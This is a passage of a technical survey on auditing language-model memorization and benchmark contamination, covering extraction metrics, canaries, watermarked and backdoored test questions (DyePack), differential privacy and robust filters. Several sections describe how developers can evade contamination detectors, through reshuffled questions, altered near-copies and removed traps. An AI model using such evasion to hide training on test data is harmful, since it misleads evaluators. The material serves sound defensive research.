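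Ippolito and colleagues also tried an approximate rule that counted a continuation as memorized if its BLEU score against the original, which measures how many short word runs the two texts share, was above 0.75. This found up to twice as many memorized passages as exact matching. They chose the cutoff by looking at examples and warn that it probably includes some passages that a person wouldn't call copies and misses some that a person would. Later audits often use token edits instead, and count a continuation as memorized if it is within, say, five edits of the original.

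Both rules can still miss memorized text if the auditor looks only at the single most likely continuation. Chatbots normally choose tokens partly at random, so users who enter the same prompt get different answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore counts a passage as recoverable if n attempts would produce it at least once with probability p or higher. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the condition is

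1 − (1 − q)^n ≥ p

If q is 0.1 percent, a user would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of success. An auditor with access to the model's weights doesn't have to make those attempts.

A passage from *The Great Gatsby* shows how much the rule matters. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested the passage on Llama 1 13B in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. The model's most likely continuation differed slightly from the novel, so the standard test would have counted it as a failed extraction. With random sampling, however, the model would produce the exact text about one time in seven, and a version within five edits at least 72 percent of the time.

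The second figure is a lower bound, because the team added up only the probabilities of the close versions its search found. Estimating such figures by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage, while the search takes about as much computation as 20 attempts.

The same study applied four rules to 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles that OLMo 2 32B had trained on:

| Rule for recovery | Exact match | Within five token edits |
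|---|---|---|
| Most likely continuation only | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% per attempt | 1.42% | 2.57% |

A developer could thus report either 0.61 or 2.57 percent for the same model and passages. Few of the matches under the looser rules seem to be due to chance, since the rates stayed near zero on 5,000 passages from articles published after the model was trained. In *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages counted as recoverable from Llama 2 70B only when the team accepted close versions. The model had no chance of producing the exact text of 1,289 of them, sometimes because of a detail like a space after a dash.

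### Completing text after its removal

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can still complete a passage after its developer has removed it from the training data. They trained GPT-2-style models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. For every training document, they gave the model the first 25 tokens and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 of these 50-token sequences. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those sequences and trained a new model from scratch.

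The new model still completed about 40 percent of the deleted sequences. The team repeated the experiment with stricter filters. The strictest deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. It removed about 31 percent of the training data, yet the retrained model still completed about 1 percent of the sequences. Results were similar for all model sizes.

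Much of the text that survived exact removal came from web templates. One example, from a genealogy site, has questions about where the Irish McSweeney family came from and what its coat of arms is. The site has the same questions about the Ragsdale family, so a model can learn the template from other pages and take the name from the prompt. The team searched the original data for near-copies of a few randomly chosen surviving texts and found some for each.

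As the filters became stricter, more of the surviving sequences were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, and a GPT-2 model trained on different data could also complete a larger share of them. The team found no case of a model composing the missing text creatively.

The 40 percent figure is probably too high for novels or private letters. The team tested only the openings of web pages, where templates are common, and required 25 matching tokens instead of the usual 50, though they also ran a version with longer sequences. Memorized web text contains a lot of templated material. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that a partly trained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters completed many of its training documents, especially software licences and other boilerplate.

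In a second set of experiments, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned newer models on altered copies of texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen, such as a recent news article. The copies shared no run of text of the chosen length with the original. Some kinds of alteration failed, but others made the models reproduce the original exactly or almost exactly, and larger models generally did better. Each original was only about 1,000 characters long, and the team made up to 2,000 altered copies of it. A dishonest developer could create such training data on purpose, but it is unlikely to arise by accident.

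### What "absent from the training data" means

These results limit what a developer can prove by searching its training data. The developer may truthfully say that no 50-token run of a text occurs in the data, even though the model learned the text from near-copies. Searching for shorter runs would catch more near-copies, but Liu and colleagues found that someone who deliberately alters copies can avoid overlap at any reasonable length.

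The researchers recommend new similarity measures but argue that a better distance measure alone won't fix the definition of when a text counts as part of a dataset. Nobody could have made the altered copies without having the whole original. The text therefore influenced the dataset even though no document contained it, and comparing the finished documents doesn't show how the developer made them. A convincing claim that a text was absent would need records of the data's origin and processing, a search for near-copies, and a test of the finished model.

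In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) reply that Liu and colleagues wrongly treated near-copies as absent. They count a passage as part of the training data if it is within a chosen number of edits of some training passage of the same length. This answers the genealogy example well, because the model did see nearly the same words. It doesn't resolve the second experiment, because the altered copies could differ from the original by far more than a few edits, and a limit high enough to include them could also include unrelated text.

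The disagreement over the definition matters less than it seems to for many copyright and privacy questions. If a model outputs someone's medical record, the harm is much the same whether it learned the record from an exact copy or an altered one. The definition matters most when the developer makes a claim about the data itself.

### Comparing with text the model never saw

An outsider can strengthen the inference from completion to training by running the same test on comparable text that the model can't have seen. Cooper, Swanberg and their team turn this comparison into a statistical test. The auditor scores N unseen control passages and one suspect passage in the same way, then calculates

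p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect) / (N + 1)

If the suspect passage scores higher than all 99 controls, the p-value is 0.01. An auditor who reports memorization only when the p-value is at most 0.01 will wrongly flag at most 1 percent of unseen passages, provided they resemble the controls.

The team applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training. With 10-token suffixes, the model exactly completed 7.54 percent of the training passages. The false-positive rate was 1.84 percent, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary predictability. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, which is much better evidence of memorization because predictability could explain a smaller share of the completions.

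A dispute about copyrighted books raises the same issue. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce as much as 85 to 90 percent of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure combines matches as short as five words across 100 outputs per excerpt. The prompts were detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a model could produce some matches by rearranging words from the prompt. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was 20 to 51 percent even though no output contained a match longer than 20 words.

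The study did not test books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how much coverage arises without memorization. It presented a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on synthetic stories as showing almost no extraction, but that version still had 19.4 percent coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale*. Some of that coverage may not be error, because GPT-4o may have memorized parts of the novel.

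Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. The study is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can make models output memorized text, but its coverage figures don't show how much of a book the models have memorized.

### Planting text to measure what an audit misses

Comparison with unseen text controls false alarms. To measure misses, auditors need to know how often each passage appeared in the model's training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Both models in a pair were trained on the same ordinary web text, but the team added book passages, biographies, chats and test questions to one model's data. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer of these counts for small datasets. They first removed 7,540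 ordinary documents that matched the inserted texts, so that the counts would be accurate.

The texts with zero copies come from the same sources as the rest, so they make a fair comparison group, which the contamination detectors in the previous section often lacked. They also let researchers see which measures detect weak memorization. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens assigned significantly higher average probability to Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in its training data than to unseen passages. Exact completion showed a difference only at 16 or more copies, so an audit based on it would have missed the effect of four copies.

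The results also depend on the prompt. For biographies that appeared 16 times, the same model supplied missing details with close to 100 percent accuracy when the prompt contained most of the other details, but did much worse when it contained only the name. Another test asked the model to match usernames from the inserted chats with descriptions of the people behind them, choosing from ten options each time. It did little better than guessing when given a username and asked for the description, but was correct up to 34 percent of the time when given a description and asked for the username. Wei and colleagues therefore treat all such results as lower bounds on what a model remembers.

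An audit that tests only for exact wording can also miss memorized facts. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, paraphrases added relatively little to verbatim memorization, but the Hubble models that trained only on paraphrased biographies could still supply people's personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times, the larger of these models, given only a name, supplied the details more accurately than the model trained on exact copies. A privacy audit should therefore ask for the facts in several ways as well as test for the original sentences.

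### Choosing passages from a book

A random sample gives a fair average but can miss a work that the model has memorized almost entirely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. If a model had memorized one book in a thousand and an auditor tested a passage from each of 300 random books, the auditor would have a 74 percent chance of missing every memorized book.

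To look for such cases, the team tested 14 models on 200 books. They picked half of the books at random and the rest to include popular and obscure titles as well as works connected with a lawsuit against Meta. Within each book, they moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, so nearly every part of the text appeared in many suffixes. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one recoverable suffix. The results for Llama 3.1 70B show how far this depends on both the book and the required probability:

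| Minimum probability per attempt | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 75.4% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 43.3% | 0.1% |

Prefix length can matter even more. At a minimum probability of 0.1 percent, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5 percent with the standard 50-token prefixes and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes, so an audit that used only the standard length would have missed most of the memorized text.

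The team also ran the procedure on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. In one of them, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no suffix had a probability above 10^−13 percent. In a second check, Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still complete famous quotations in one of the books, including passages from the King James Bible. Recovering a widely copied passage is therefore poor evidence that a model trained on a particular book.

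The auditor supplies the real text before every suffix, so high coverage doesn't mean that a user could easily obtain the book. *Harry Potter* was an exception, because the team got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole book from only its first few words.

Cooper, Swanberg and their team separate memorization from practical recovery more sharply. They counted a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorized if Llama 3.1 70B gave it a higher probability than any passage in a newer book by the same author. By this rule, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of the novel. But a user with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to recover only 12.3 percent of the novel exactly, and passages near the threshold would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts. The 68.5 percent figure also depends on a single comparison book, so it lacks the guaranteed false-alarm rate of the Wikipedia test.

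### What a clean audit may claim

An auditor who recovers nothing can make a claim such as: "We tested every passage of this book with prefixes of 50, 200 and 800 tokens, and found none that the model had at least a 95 percent chance of reproducing, within five edits, in 1,000 attempts." The report should also say how often the same procedure recovers text that a model is known to have memorized. An auditor can measure this by running the procedure on the Hubble models and reporting the share of inserted texts it recovers at each number of copies.

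A clean audit result applies only to the system that the auditor tested. Testing through a chat service measures the model together with any output filter, so the result may no longer hold if the company changes the filter or releases the weights. It also does not show that the model never trained on the text. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished models showed no memorization of them.

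A prompt that the audit didn't test might still extract memorized text. Only the training method can limit what any possible prompt could reveal. Differential privacy, for example, mathematically bounds the influence of each training record.

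## Planted marks, private tests and privacy bounds

An auditor who accuses a developer of training on a test should be able to say how often the same evidence would appear against an innocent developer. Nobody knows that rate for most of the detectors described above. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. The auditor would need to see how the model behaves when trained without the disputed text, and outsiders can't retrain a large commercial model. Comparing the published text with unpublished drafts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn Harry Potter's name at random from a list. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than the rejected names, because its training data would include reviews and fan pages.

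Owners of a test or a book can avoid this problem by planting something random in the text before publishing it. Because they control the random choice, they can calculate how a model that never saw the text would score.

### One mark in a thousand

Suppose the owner of a benchmark generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and publishes it with the questions. To test a suspect model, the owner ranks all 1,000 strings by the probability the model assigns to them. If the model was never exposed to the published string, its ranking can't depend on which string was picked, so the published string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. An owner who accuses whenever the published string ranks in the top k of N strings has a false-accusation rate of at most k/N.

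This reasoning doesn't depend on how the model works or whether its developer is honest. A developer who rewrites the test before training on it may remove the string, and the model then contains no information about which string was drawn. Suppose the string would rank first in 60 percent of models trained on the unaltered test. Removing it lowers the detection rate from 60 to 0.1 percent, but an innocent developer's risk of being wrongly flagged stays at 0.1 percent.

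The guarantee depends on the owner. Zhang and colleagues require a uniformly random draw and a string that doesn't influence other text on the web, such as a meaningless code that only automated crawlers read. A dishonest owner could also wait until after publishing the string to choose the 999 alternatives, and pick ones to which every model assigns a low probability. A third party should therefore store the full list and make the draw before publication. Even a sound match shows that the string reached the training data, perhaps through a copy on another website, but not that anyone put it there on purpose.

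### The order of the questions

Owners can't add a mark to a benchmark they have already published, but the order of its questions may serve as one. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability a model assigns to the questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled versions. If the published order was random, a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark should not systematically assign that order a higher probability.

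With 100 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/101. To get stronger evidence without billions of shuffles, the team divides the test into about 50 groups of neighbouring questions, compares the published and shuffled orders within each group, and combines the differences in a t-test. The false-accusation rate of this faster version only approximately matches the stated rate, but the match improves as the sample grows.

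The team tried it on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, after mixing ten tests into its 20 billion tokens of training data. The three tests that appeared once had p-values of 0.16 or higher. The seven that appeared at least ten times had p-values below one in ten billion. In another experiment, detection started to work at around four copies.

The guarantee fails when the published order isn't random. For 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files, the test flagged a model that could not have trained on them, so Oren and colleagues dropped those files. They found little sign of contamination in the public models they tested. Their lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions, but across 38 results chance would produce a value that low about 4 percent of the time.

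The method takes almost no effort if the owner shuffles the questions before publication. However, it needs access to the model's probabilities and is designed to detect accidental contamination with exact copies. A developer can defeat it by shuffling the questions again before training.

### Planted questions

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the model's answers. The benchmark's owner adds questions that contain unusual phrases. For each phrase, the owner picks one answer option at random and marks it as correct on every question with that phrase, whatever the true answer. A model trained on the benchmark tends to learn this backdoor. The auditor then checks which option the model picks most often for each phrase.

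With K options, a clean model's favourite matches the drawn option with probability 1/K. The chance that it matches at least t of B phrases is therefore

P(at least t matches) = Σ from i = t to B of C(B, i) · (1/K)^i · (1 − 1/K)^(B−i)

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases from B. For seven matches out of eight with ten options, this is about 1 in 1.4 million.

The team trained five open models for one pass on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in which a tenth of the questions were planted. The trained models matched seven or eight of the eight phrases, while the untrained ones matched at most one. Several phrases are needed because, when the team planted only one, two of the five untrained models matched it by luck.

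This protection requires the owner to publish some deliberately wrong answers and leave those questions out of the reported score. Cheng and colleagues don't promise to catch every contaminated model, because a developer may be able to remove the backdoor. But they argue that having to remove it would still deter some cheating.

### Watermarked wording

A watermark spreads the mark across the wording of the whole benchmark. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), a language model rephrases each question while slightly favouring half of its vocabulary. A secret key and the two preceding tokens determine which half it favours at each step. To test a suspect model, the auditor feeds it the questions and counts how often its predicted next tokens fall in the favoured half. A model that has not trained on the benchmark should score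 about 50 percent.

The team trained models with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, and added three watermarked tests to the data several times. The table gives the rise in each test's score and the p-value for contamination:

| Copies in training | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4.3 points, p = 0.001 | +3.1 points, p = 0.06 | +5.1 points, p = 0.000002 |
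| 8 | +9.5 points, p = 0.000003 | +9.9 points, p = 0.00003 | +10.2 points, p < 10^−12 |
| 16 | +18.2 points, p < 10^−12 | +24.9 points, p < 10^−12 | +23.5 points, p < 10^−12 |

The evidence was strongest where contamination had raised the score most, which is what an auditor wants. It was weaker on ARC-Challenge, the shortest of the three tests, because there were fewer tokens to count.

The p-value is the probability that a clean model would score at least as high as the tested model. Sander and colleagues mistakenly describe it as an upper bound on the probability that the tested model is clean. If contaminated models are rare, most accusations based on a low p-value could still be wrong.

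The test that Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) propose in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* requires only the text that a model generates. They draw 250 secret pairs of common words at random and have GPT-5 make small edits to the benchmark's questions so that the words in each pair appear together more often. They then ask the suspect model to write 20,000 questions. If the words in the secret pairs appear together more often than those in other pairs, the model has probably trained on the benchmark. As in the 1,000-string example, drawing at random puts an exact bound on the false-accusation rate.

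At a 5 percent false-accusation rate, the method detected contamination in 58 of 60 fine-tuning runs, compared with 36 for the next best method that uses only generated text. When the benchmark was diluted to 3.3 percent of the training tokens, the typical result was still significant at the 5 percent level for all four models. At 0.7 percent, it was significant only for the two larger models. The team also altered the marked text by deleting words, substituting synonyms or inserting emoji, at rates of 20 or 30 percent. The p-value stayed below 0.01 in eight of these nine tests.

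These were standard edits, so the experiment was not an adaptive test. Huang and colleagues do not claim the method survives full rewriting, and they cite earlier work showing that no watermark can survive every possible rewrite. They tested the method only in fine-tuning.

Watermarking can damage a benchmark. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) proposed replacing letters with characters that look identical to readers. Huang and colleagues found that this changed models' accuracy on MMLU by an average of 5.7 percentage points, while their own edits changed it by 0.6 points. Even so, a language-model judge flagged about 4 percent of their edited MMLU questions as no longer having the same answer.

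With STAMP, a benchmark's owner publishes one watermarked version, keeps others private, and then checks whether the published version is more predictable to the model. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) reports that the method detected a benchmark repeated four times in 2 billion tokens, where Sander's approach with a weaker watermark failed. But Huang and colleagues found that STAMP can flag clean models more often than its stated rate, which makes its p-values less reliable.

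### Copyright traps

Authors and publishers can plant marks too. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, 2024) generated unique passages, inserted them repeatedly into public-domain books, and had a partner train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens that included those books. They could not detect passages inserted 100 times, but detection reached an AUROC of 75 percent for 100-token passages inserted 1,000 times.

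This is weak evidence for an accusation about one book. If the scores of trained-on and unseen traps are normally distributed with the same spread, an auditor who accepts one false accusation in 1,000 would detect such a trap less than 2 percent of the time. Averaging the scores of about 18 marked books would raise the detection rate to 80 percent. The traps also take up a lot of space, since 1,000 copies of a 100-token passage are about as long as the average book in the experiment. Meeus and colleagues suggest hiding traps in web pages, where crawlers would collect them but readers wouldn't see them.

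Deduplication easily removes exact copies, so Shilov and colleagues designed traps that use the altered copies described earlier, which a model memorizes nearly as well as exact ones if only 4 of 100 tokens differ. With 32 tokens replaced, the AUROC was 68 percent, still higher than for a single copy. Copies with four replacements can avoid sharing any run of 50 tokens, so a filter that deletes such runs would leave them in place. The altered copies therefore protect authors against routine data cleaning, but the researchers accept that a developer who looks for traps specifically might remove them.

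### Private and newly written tests

If evaluators write new questions after a developer has finished training a model, the model can't have trained on them. This is true however the developer rewrites or conceals its training data, because the questions did not exist yet. But the guarantee lasts only while the questions stay private, and it does not rule out training on similar tasks, which *Soft Contamination* found to be common.

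Keeping a test private means trusting everyone who handles it, including the question writers, reviewers, funders and the staff who run it. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. When OpenAI announced its model's score in December 2024, it had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to train on them.

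Running a test can also leak it. An evaluator who queries a model through a company's service sends that company every question. The company may store the prompts and later train on them, using answers from a stronger model, even if nobody there intends to cheat. Evaluators can reduce this risk by running the model on their own computers, but then the developer has to trust them with the weights. They can also use each set of questions only once, which is expensive. Giving each recipient a differently marked copy might show where a leak came from, but would not prevent it.

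Outsiders can't inspect private questions for mistakes, and newly written ones may be harder or easier than those they replace. *CleanScore* (2026), an audit that compares scores on public questions and fresh rewrites, includes a check for faulty rewrites. If rewrites omit necessary information, several models should get the original question right and the rewrites wrong. Four questions from GSM8K showed this pattern, about as many as the 3.4 expected by chance. Three from ARC did, compared with 0.7 expected by chance, so a few of those rewrites may be faulty. The check can't distinguish faulty rewrites from memorization, because several models that had memorized the same original question would produce the same pattern.

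OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Pro shows that replacing a contaminated test doesn't ensure a valid one. OpenAI had recommended this benchmark after it stopped using SWE-bench Verified. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports a later audit of the 731 public tasks and estimates that about 30 percent are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and experienced software engineers judged 249 broken. Since the engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks, the true number may be higher.

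Some tasks had tests that required details missing from the instructions, so correct solutions failed. Others had tests so lax that incomplete solutions passed. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of that final score came from broken tasks. A model can pass those through a lax test, a lucky guess or memory of the original solution, none of which shows that it can do the work. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write for testing models.

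### What differential privacy guarantees

All the methods so far look for evidence of training. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, whatever the record says and however anyone later questions the model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training method M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

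P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so adding or removing one record can't make any result more than 1.65 times as likely. In practice, developers usually get this guarantee by capping each record's effect on every training step and adding random noise. Most such methods also allow a tiny extra probability, δ, that the bound does not cover.

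Differential privacy limits every possible test for whether a record was in the training data. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) explains that such a test's detection rate can be at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate. At ε = 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, no auditor or attacker could detect a single record, including a planted mark, more than 1.65 percent of the time.

Related copies weaken the guarantee quickly. Removing ten copies of a record takes ten steps, and each step can change the probability by a factor of 1.65. The total factor is e^(10 × 0.5), or about 148. The table shows the highest detection rate that the definition permits at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent:

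| Related records | Largest probability ratio | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 2.72% |
| 5 | 12.2 | 12.2% |
| 10 | 148 | 99.3% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks may be much less successful. But with ten copies, the guarantee no longer rules out near-certain detection. Ten paraphrases of a medical history count as ten records, just as identical copies would, so a developer who misses them during deduplication will overestimate how well the guarantee protects the patient. A developer can instead treat everything about one person as a single record, but first has to find all of it.

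Private training also makes models less capable. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025, with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. By Google's comparison, it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Google detected no memorization when it prompted the model with 50-token prefixes from the training data. An ε of 2 allows one sequence to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 7.4, but ten sequences can change it by a factor of up to about 485 million, so a fact that appears on many web pages is effectively unprotected.

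Outsiders can't confirm the guarantee by querying the finished model, because a failed attack doesn't prove that the developer added the right amount of noise. They have to inspect the training or trust the developer's account of it.

### Inspecting the training record

An inspector with access to the training process could check a developer's claims directly. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose protocols for proving which data produced a model. In one version, the developer stores intermediate copies of the model and commits to the training data by giving the inspector cryptographic hashes of it. The inspector then picks segments of the training run, reruns them on the declared data, and checks that each one leads to the next stored copy.

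Repeating a randomly chosen 3 percent of the run would take about 3 percent as much computation as the original training, plus storage for the intermediate copies. Suppose the run has 10,000 segments and the inspector repeats 300. If the developer used undeclared data in 1 percent of the segments, the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of repeating at least one of them, but the chance falls to 3 percent if the developer used it in only one segment. Inspectors should therefore always repeat the final segments, because a short period of training on test questions at the end can raise scores while leaving little trace for detectors that examine only the model. Results also vary slightly between computers, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences, and the effect of a few undeclared questions might fall within that tolerance.

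Even an accurate record may be incomplete. If the run started from an existing model, the record doesn't cover that model's earlier training. If another model rewrote the test questions before they entered the dataset, the hashes will match the rewritten text but won't show its source. The developer could also train the model further after the inspection, and the inspector would miss this without checking that the released weights match the last stored copy.

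Proving that a developer used a document takes less evidence than proving that the developer didn't. One verified segment containing the document is enough to show use. To show that a benchmark had no influence, the inspector would need records from the first random weights to the released model, including the sources of all synthetic data and the training records of any model that generated it. The inspector would then have to search all of these for test questions, and reworded questions would still be hard to recognize.

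## Stronger filters: secret keys, certified ranges and added layers

Some filters have a mathematical guarantee instead of a measured miss rate, but the strongest guarantees cover the narrowest range of changes. Cryptography can make errors practically impossible to find when the items are exact copies or differ in a limited number of bits. Certified text classifiers typically tolerate one or two edits. Trained classifiers and language-model judges catch many paraphrases, but researchers can only measure their performance and cannot prove how they will do against an evader who adapts.

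### What a secret key protects

A Bloom filter, the compact table that Dolma used to find exact repeats, always matches the items on its list but sometimes wrongly matches others. Storing a million items with a false-match rate of 0.1 percent takes at least 10 million bits, or about 1.2 megabytes. The usual analysis assumes that the people submitting items know nothing about the table's random choices.

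*Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) drops that assumption. One of its examples is a mail system that stores approved senders in a Bloom filter. A spammer who can see which messages arrive may learn enough to find many unapproved addresses that the filter accepts.

Security is defined as a game in which the adversary picks the list, submits up to t items, sees the filter's answer to each, and then names a new item that is not on the list. The filter is resilient if the chance that this item matches is at most ε, the filter's guaranteed error rate for ordinary items.

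Naor and Yogev prove that, against adversaries with realistic computing power, a memory-saving filter can be resilient if and only if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography already assumes they exist. To build such a filter, the operator scrambles every item with a secret key before storing it or looking it up. The scrambled items look random to anyone without the key, so earlier answers don't help an attacker find new false matches. The key takes very little memory, and an implementation using the encryption hardware in modern processors was essentially as fast as an ordinary Bloom filter. A second design withstands even adversaries with unlimited computing power, but its memory grows with the number of queries.

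The operator can replace a leaked key by rebuilding the table. But the protection depends on keeping the key secret from evaders, so it suits checks run on servers better than those run on users' devices.

The theorem limits only false matches. If the list holds banned texts, a reworded text is not on it, and a filter with a false-match rate of 0.1 percent will miss it 99.9 percent of the time. Scrambling items before a similarity check wouldn't help, because it makes near-copies look as different as unrelated items.

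MinHash belongs to a family of similarity-search methods called locality-sensitive hashing. *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (2024) shows that deliberately chosen queries can make such a search return nothing even though a close item exists. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) describes searches that stay correct with high probability even when each query depends on earlier answers. These methods fix the search failure, but an item with a low similarity score still passes the safety check.

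### Hashes that preserve distance

Property-preserving hashes allow for small differences between items. They turn each item into a short code, and a separate procedure compares two codes to work out whether the original items have some property, such as differing in only a few bits. *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions* (Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) defines the strongest version, in which an evader who knows the whole hash function still has only a negligible chance of finding a pair of items for which the procedure gives the wrong answer.

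The main results concern strings of n bits. The procedure must output "close" if two strings differ in fewer than d(1 − ε) positions and "far" if they differ in more than d(1 + ε). In between, either output is acceptable.

One construction by Boyle and colleagues picks many overlapping subsets of positions, applies a cryptographic hash to each subset, and counts how many hashes match between two strings. Suppose each string has a million bits and each subset covers 10,000 of them. If the strings differ in 10 positions, about 90 percent of randomly chosen subsets contain none of the differences, so their hashes match. With 500 differences, fewer than 1 percent match. Boyle and colleagues choose the subsets so that the counts distinguish close strings from far ones for every possible pair. To cause an error, an evader would have to find two different inputs with the same cryptographic hash.

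The hardness assumption therefore replaces the secret key, so the operator can publish the function or run it on users' devices. But the construction works only for distances that are small compared with the string's length. Boyle and colleagues also prove that some comparisons, such as deciding whether two strings differ in more than half of their positions, allow no compression. In *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (2021), Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin later removed the zone where either answer is acceptable and proved that their hashes are close to the minimum possible length.

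Bit distance is still a poor measure of meaning. In standard text encoding, "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by two bits. Adding a space before the first sentence shifts every letter by one place, which changes about 60 bits but not the meaning. A property-preserving hash would reflect both distances correctly, but a filter for dangerous medical advice would need to treat the first pair as far apart and the second as close together.

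### An image hash with no misses inside its range

In *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025) built a hash of this kind for images. It measures the total change in pixel values between two images, counting increases and decreases separately. The hash represents each image as a polynomial in which every pixel has its own factor, repeated as many times as the pixel's value, and keeps only the coefficients of the lowest-degree terms. When the software divides one image's polynomial by the other's, the unchanged parts cancel. If the remaining change is within the limit, the software recovers its size exactly.

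An image within the limit therefore always matches, even if the evader knows the function. This part of the guarantee needs no hardness assumption. The team could only estimate the chance of a false match, at less than one in 2^51 for ordinary images of 224 by 224 pixels, and could not prove that nobody can deliberately cause one.

Similar images don't need to have similar codes. In one test, changing one pixel value by one step altered nearly all of a hash's roughly 2,000 coefficients. The argument that similarity codes must be stable applies when software compares the codes directly, but not when it uses a separate comparison procedure.

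The guaranteed range is narrow, however. On a set of 9,459 photographs, the team could raise the limit to about 0.8 percent of the largest possible change before any two photographs matched. A moderate increase in brightness changed images by more than four times that limit, although it scored only 0.026 on a measure of perceptual difference, where values below 0.2 usually mean that two images look alike. Raising the limit about sixfold would cover that change, but at that limit nearly 2 percent of photograph pairs matched. Even a 1 percent match rate would mean that each upload matched about 10,000 entries on a list of a million images.

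The method is also slow. At a limit of 1 percent, comparing two color images took about 13 seconds, so checking one upload against a million images would take about 150 days on the same setup. Splitting the work across many computers could shorten that, but by the team's formula each hash would still take up more than twice as much space as the uncompressed image. The method might suit a short list of important images, but it can't replace PDQ on a large platform.

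### Certificates for text classifiers

Some text classifiers can produce a certificate for a particular input, which is a proof that no combination of up to r edits, however skillfully chosen, would change the verdict.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) gets its certificates by deleting words at random. It labels thousands of shortened versions of a text and takes the most common label. The original and an edited copy often produce the same shortened version, because the deletions remove the edited words.

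Suppose the software deletes each word with a probability of 90 percent. If an evader replaces k words, all of them disappear from a share 0.9^k of the shortened versions, so the winning label can lose at most 1 − 0.9^k of the votes. If there are two labels and the winner has a share v, the verdict cannot change as long as

v − (1 − 0.9^k) > 1/2

If a verdict wins 75 percent of the votes, no two replacements can change it, because it keeps at least 56 percent. Three replacements could lower its share to 48 percent. The software estimates the vote share from a sample, so the certificates hold with 95 percent confidence.

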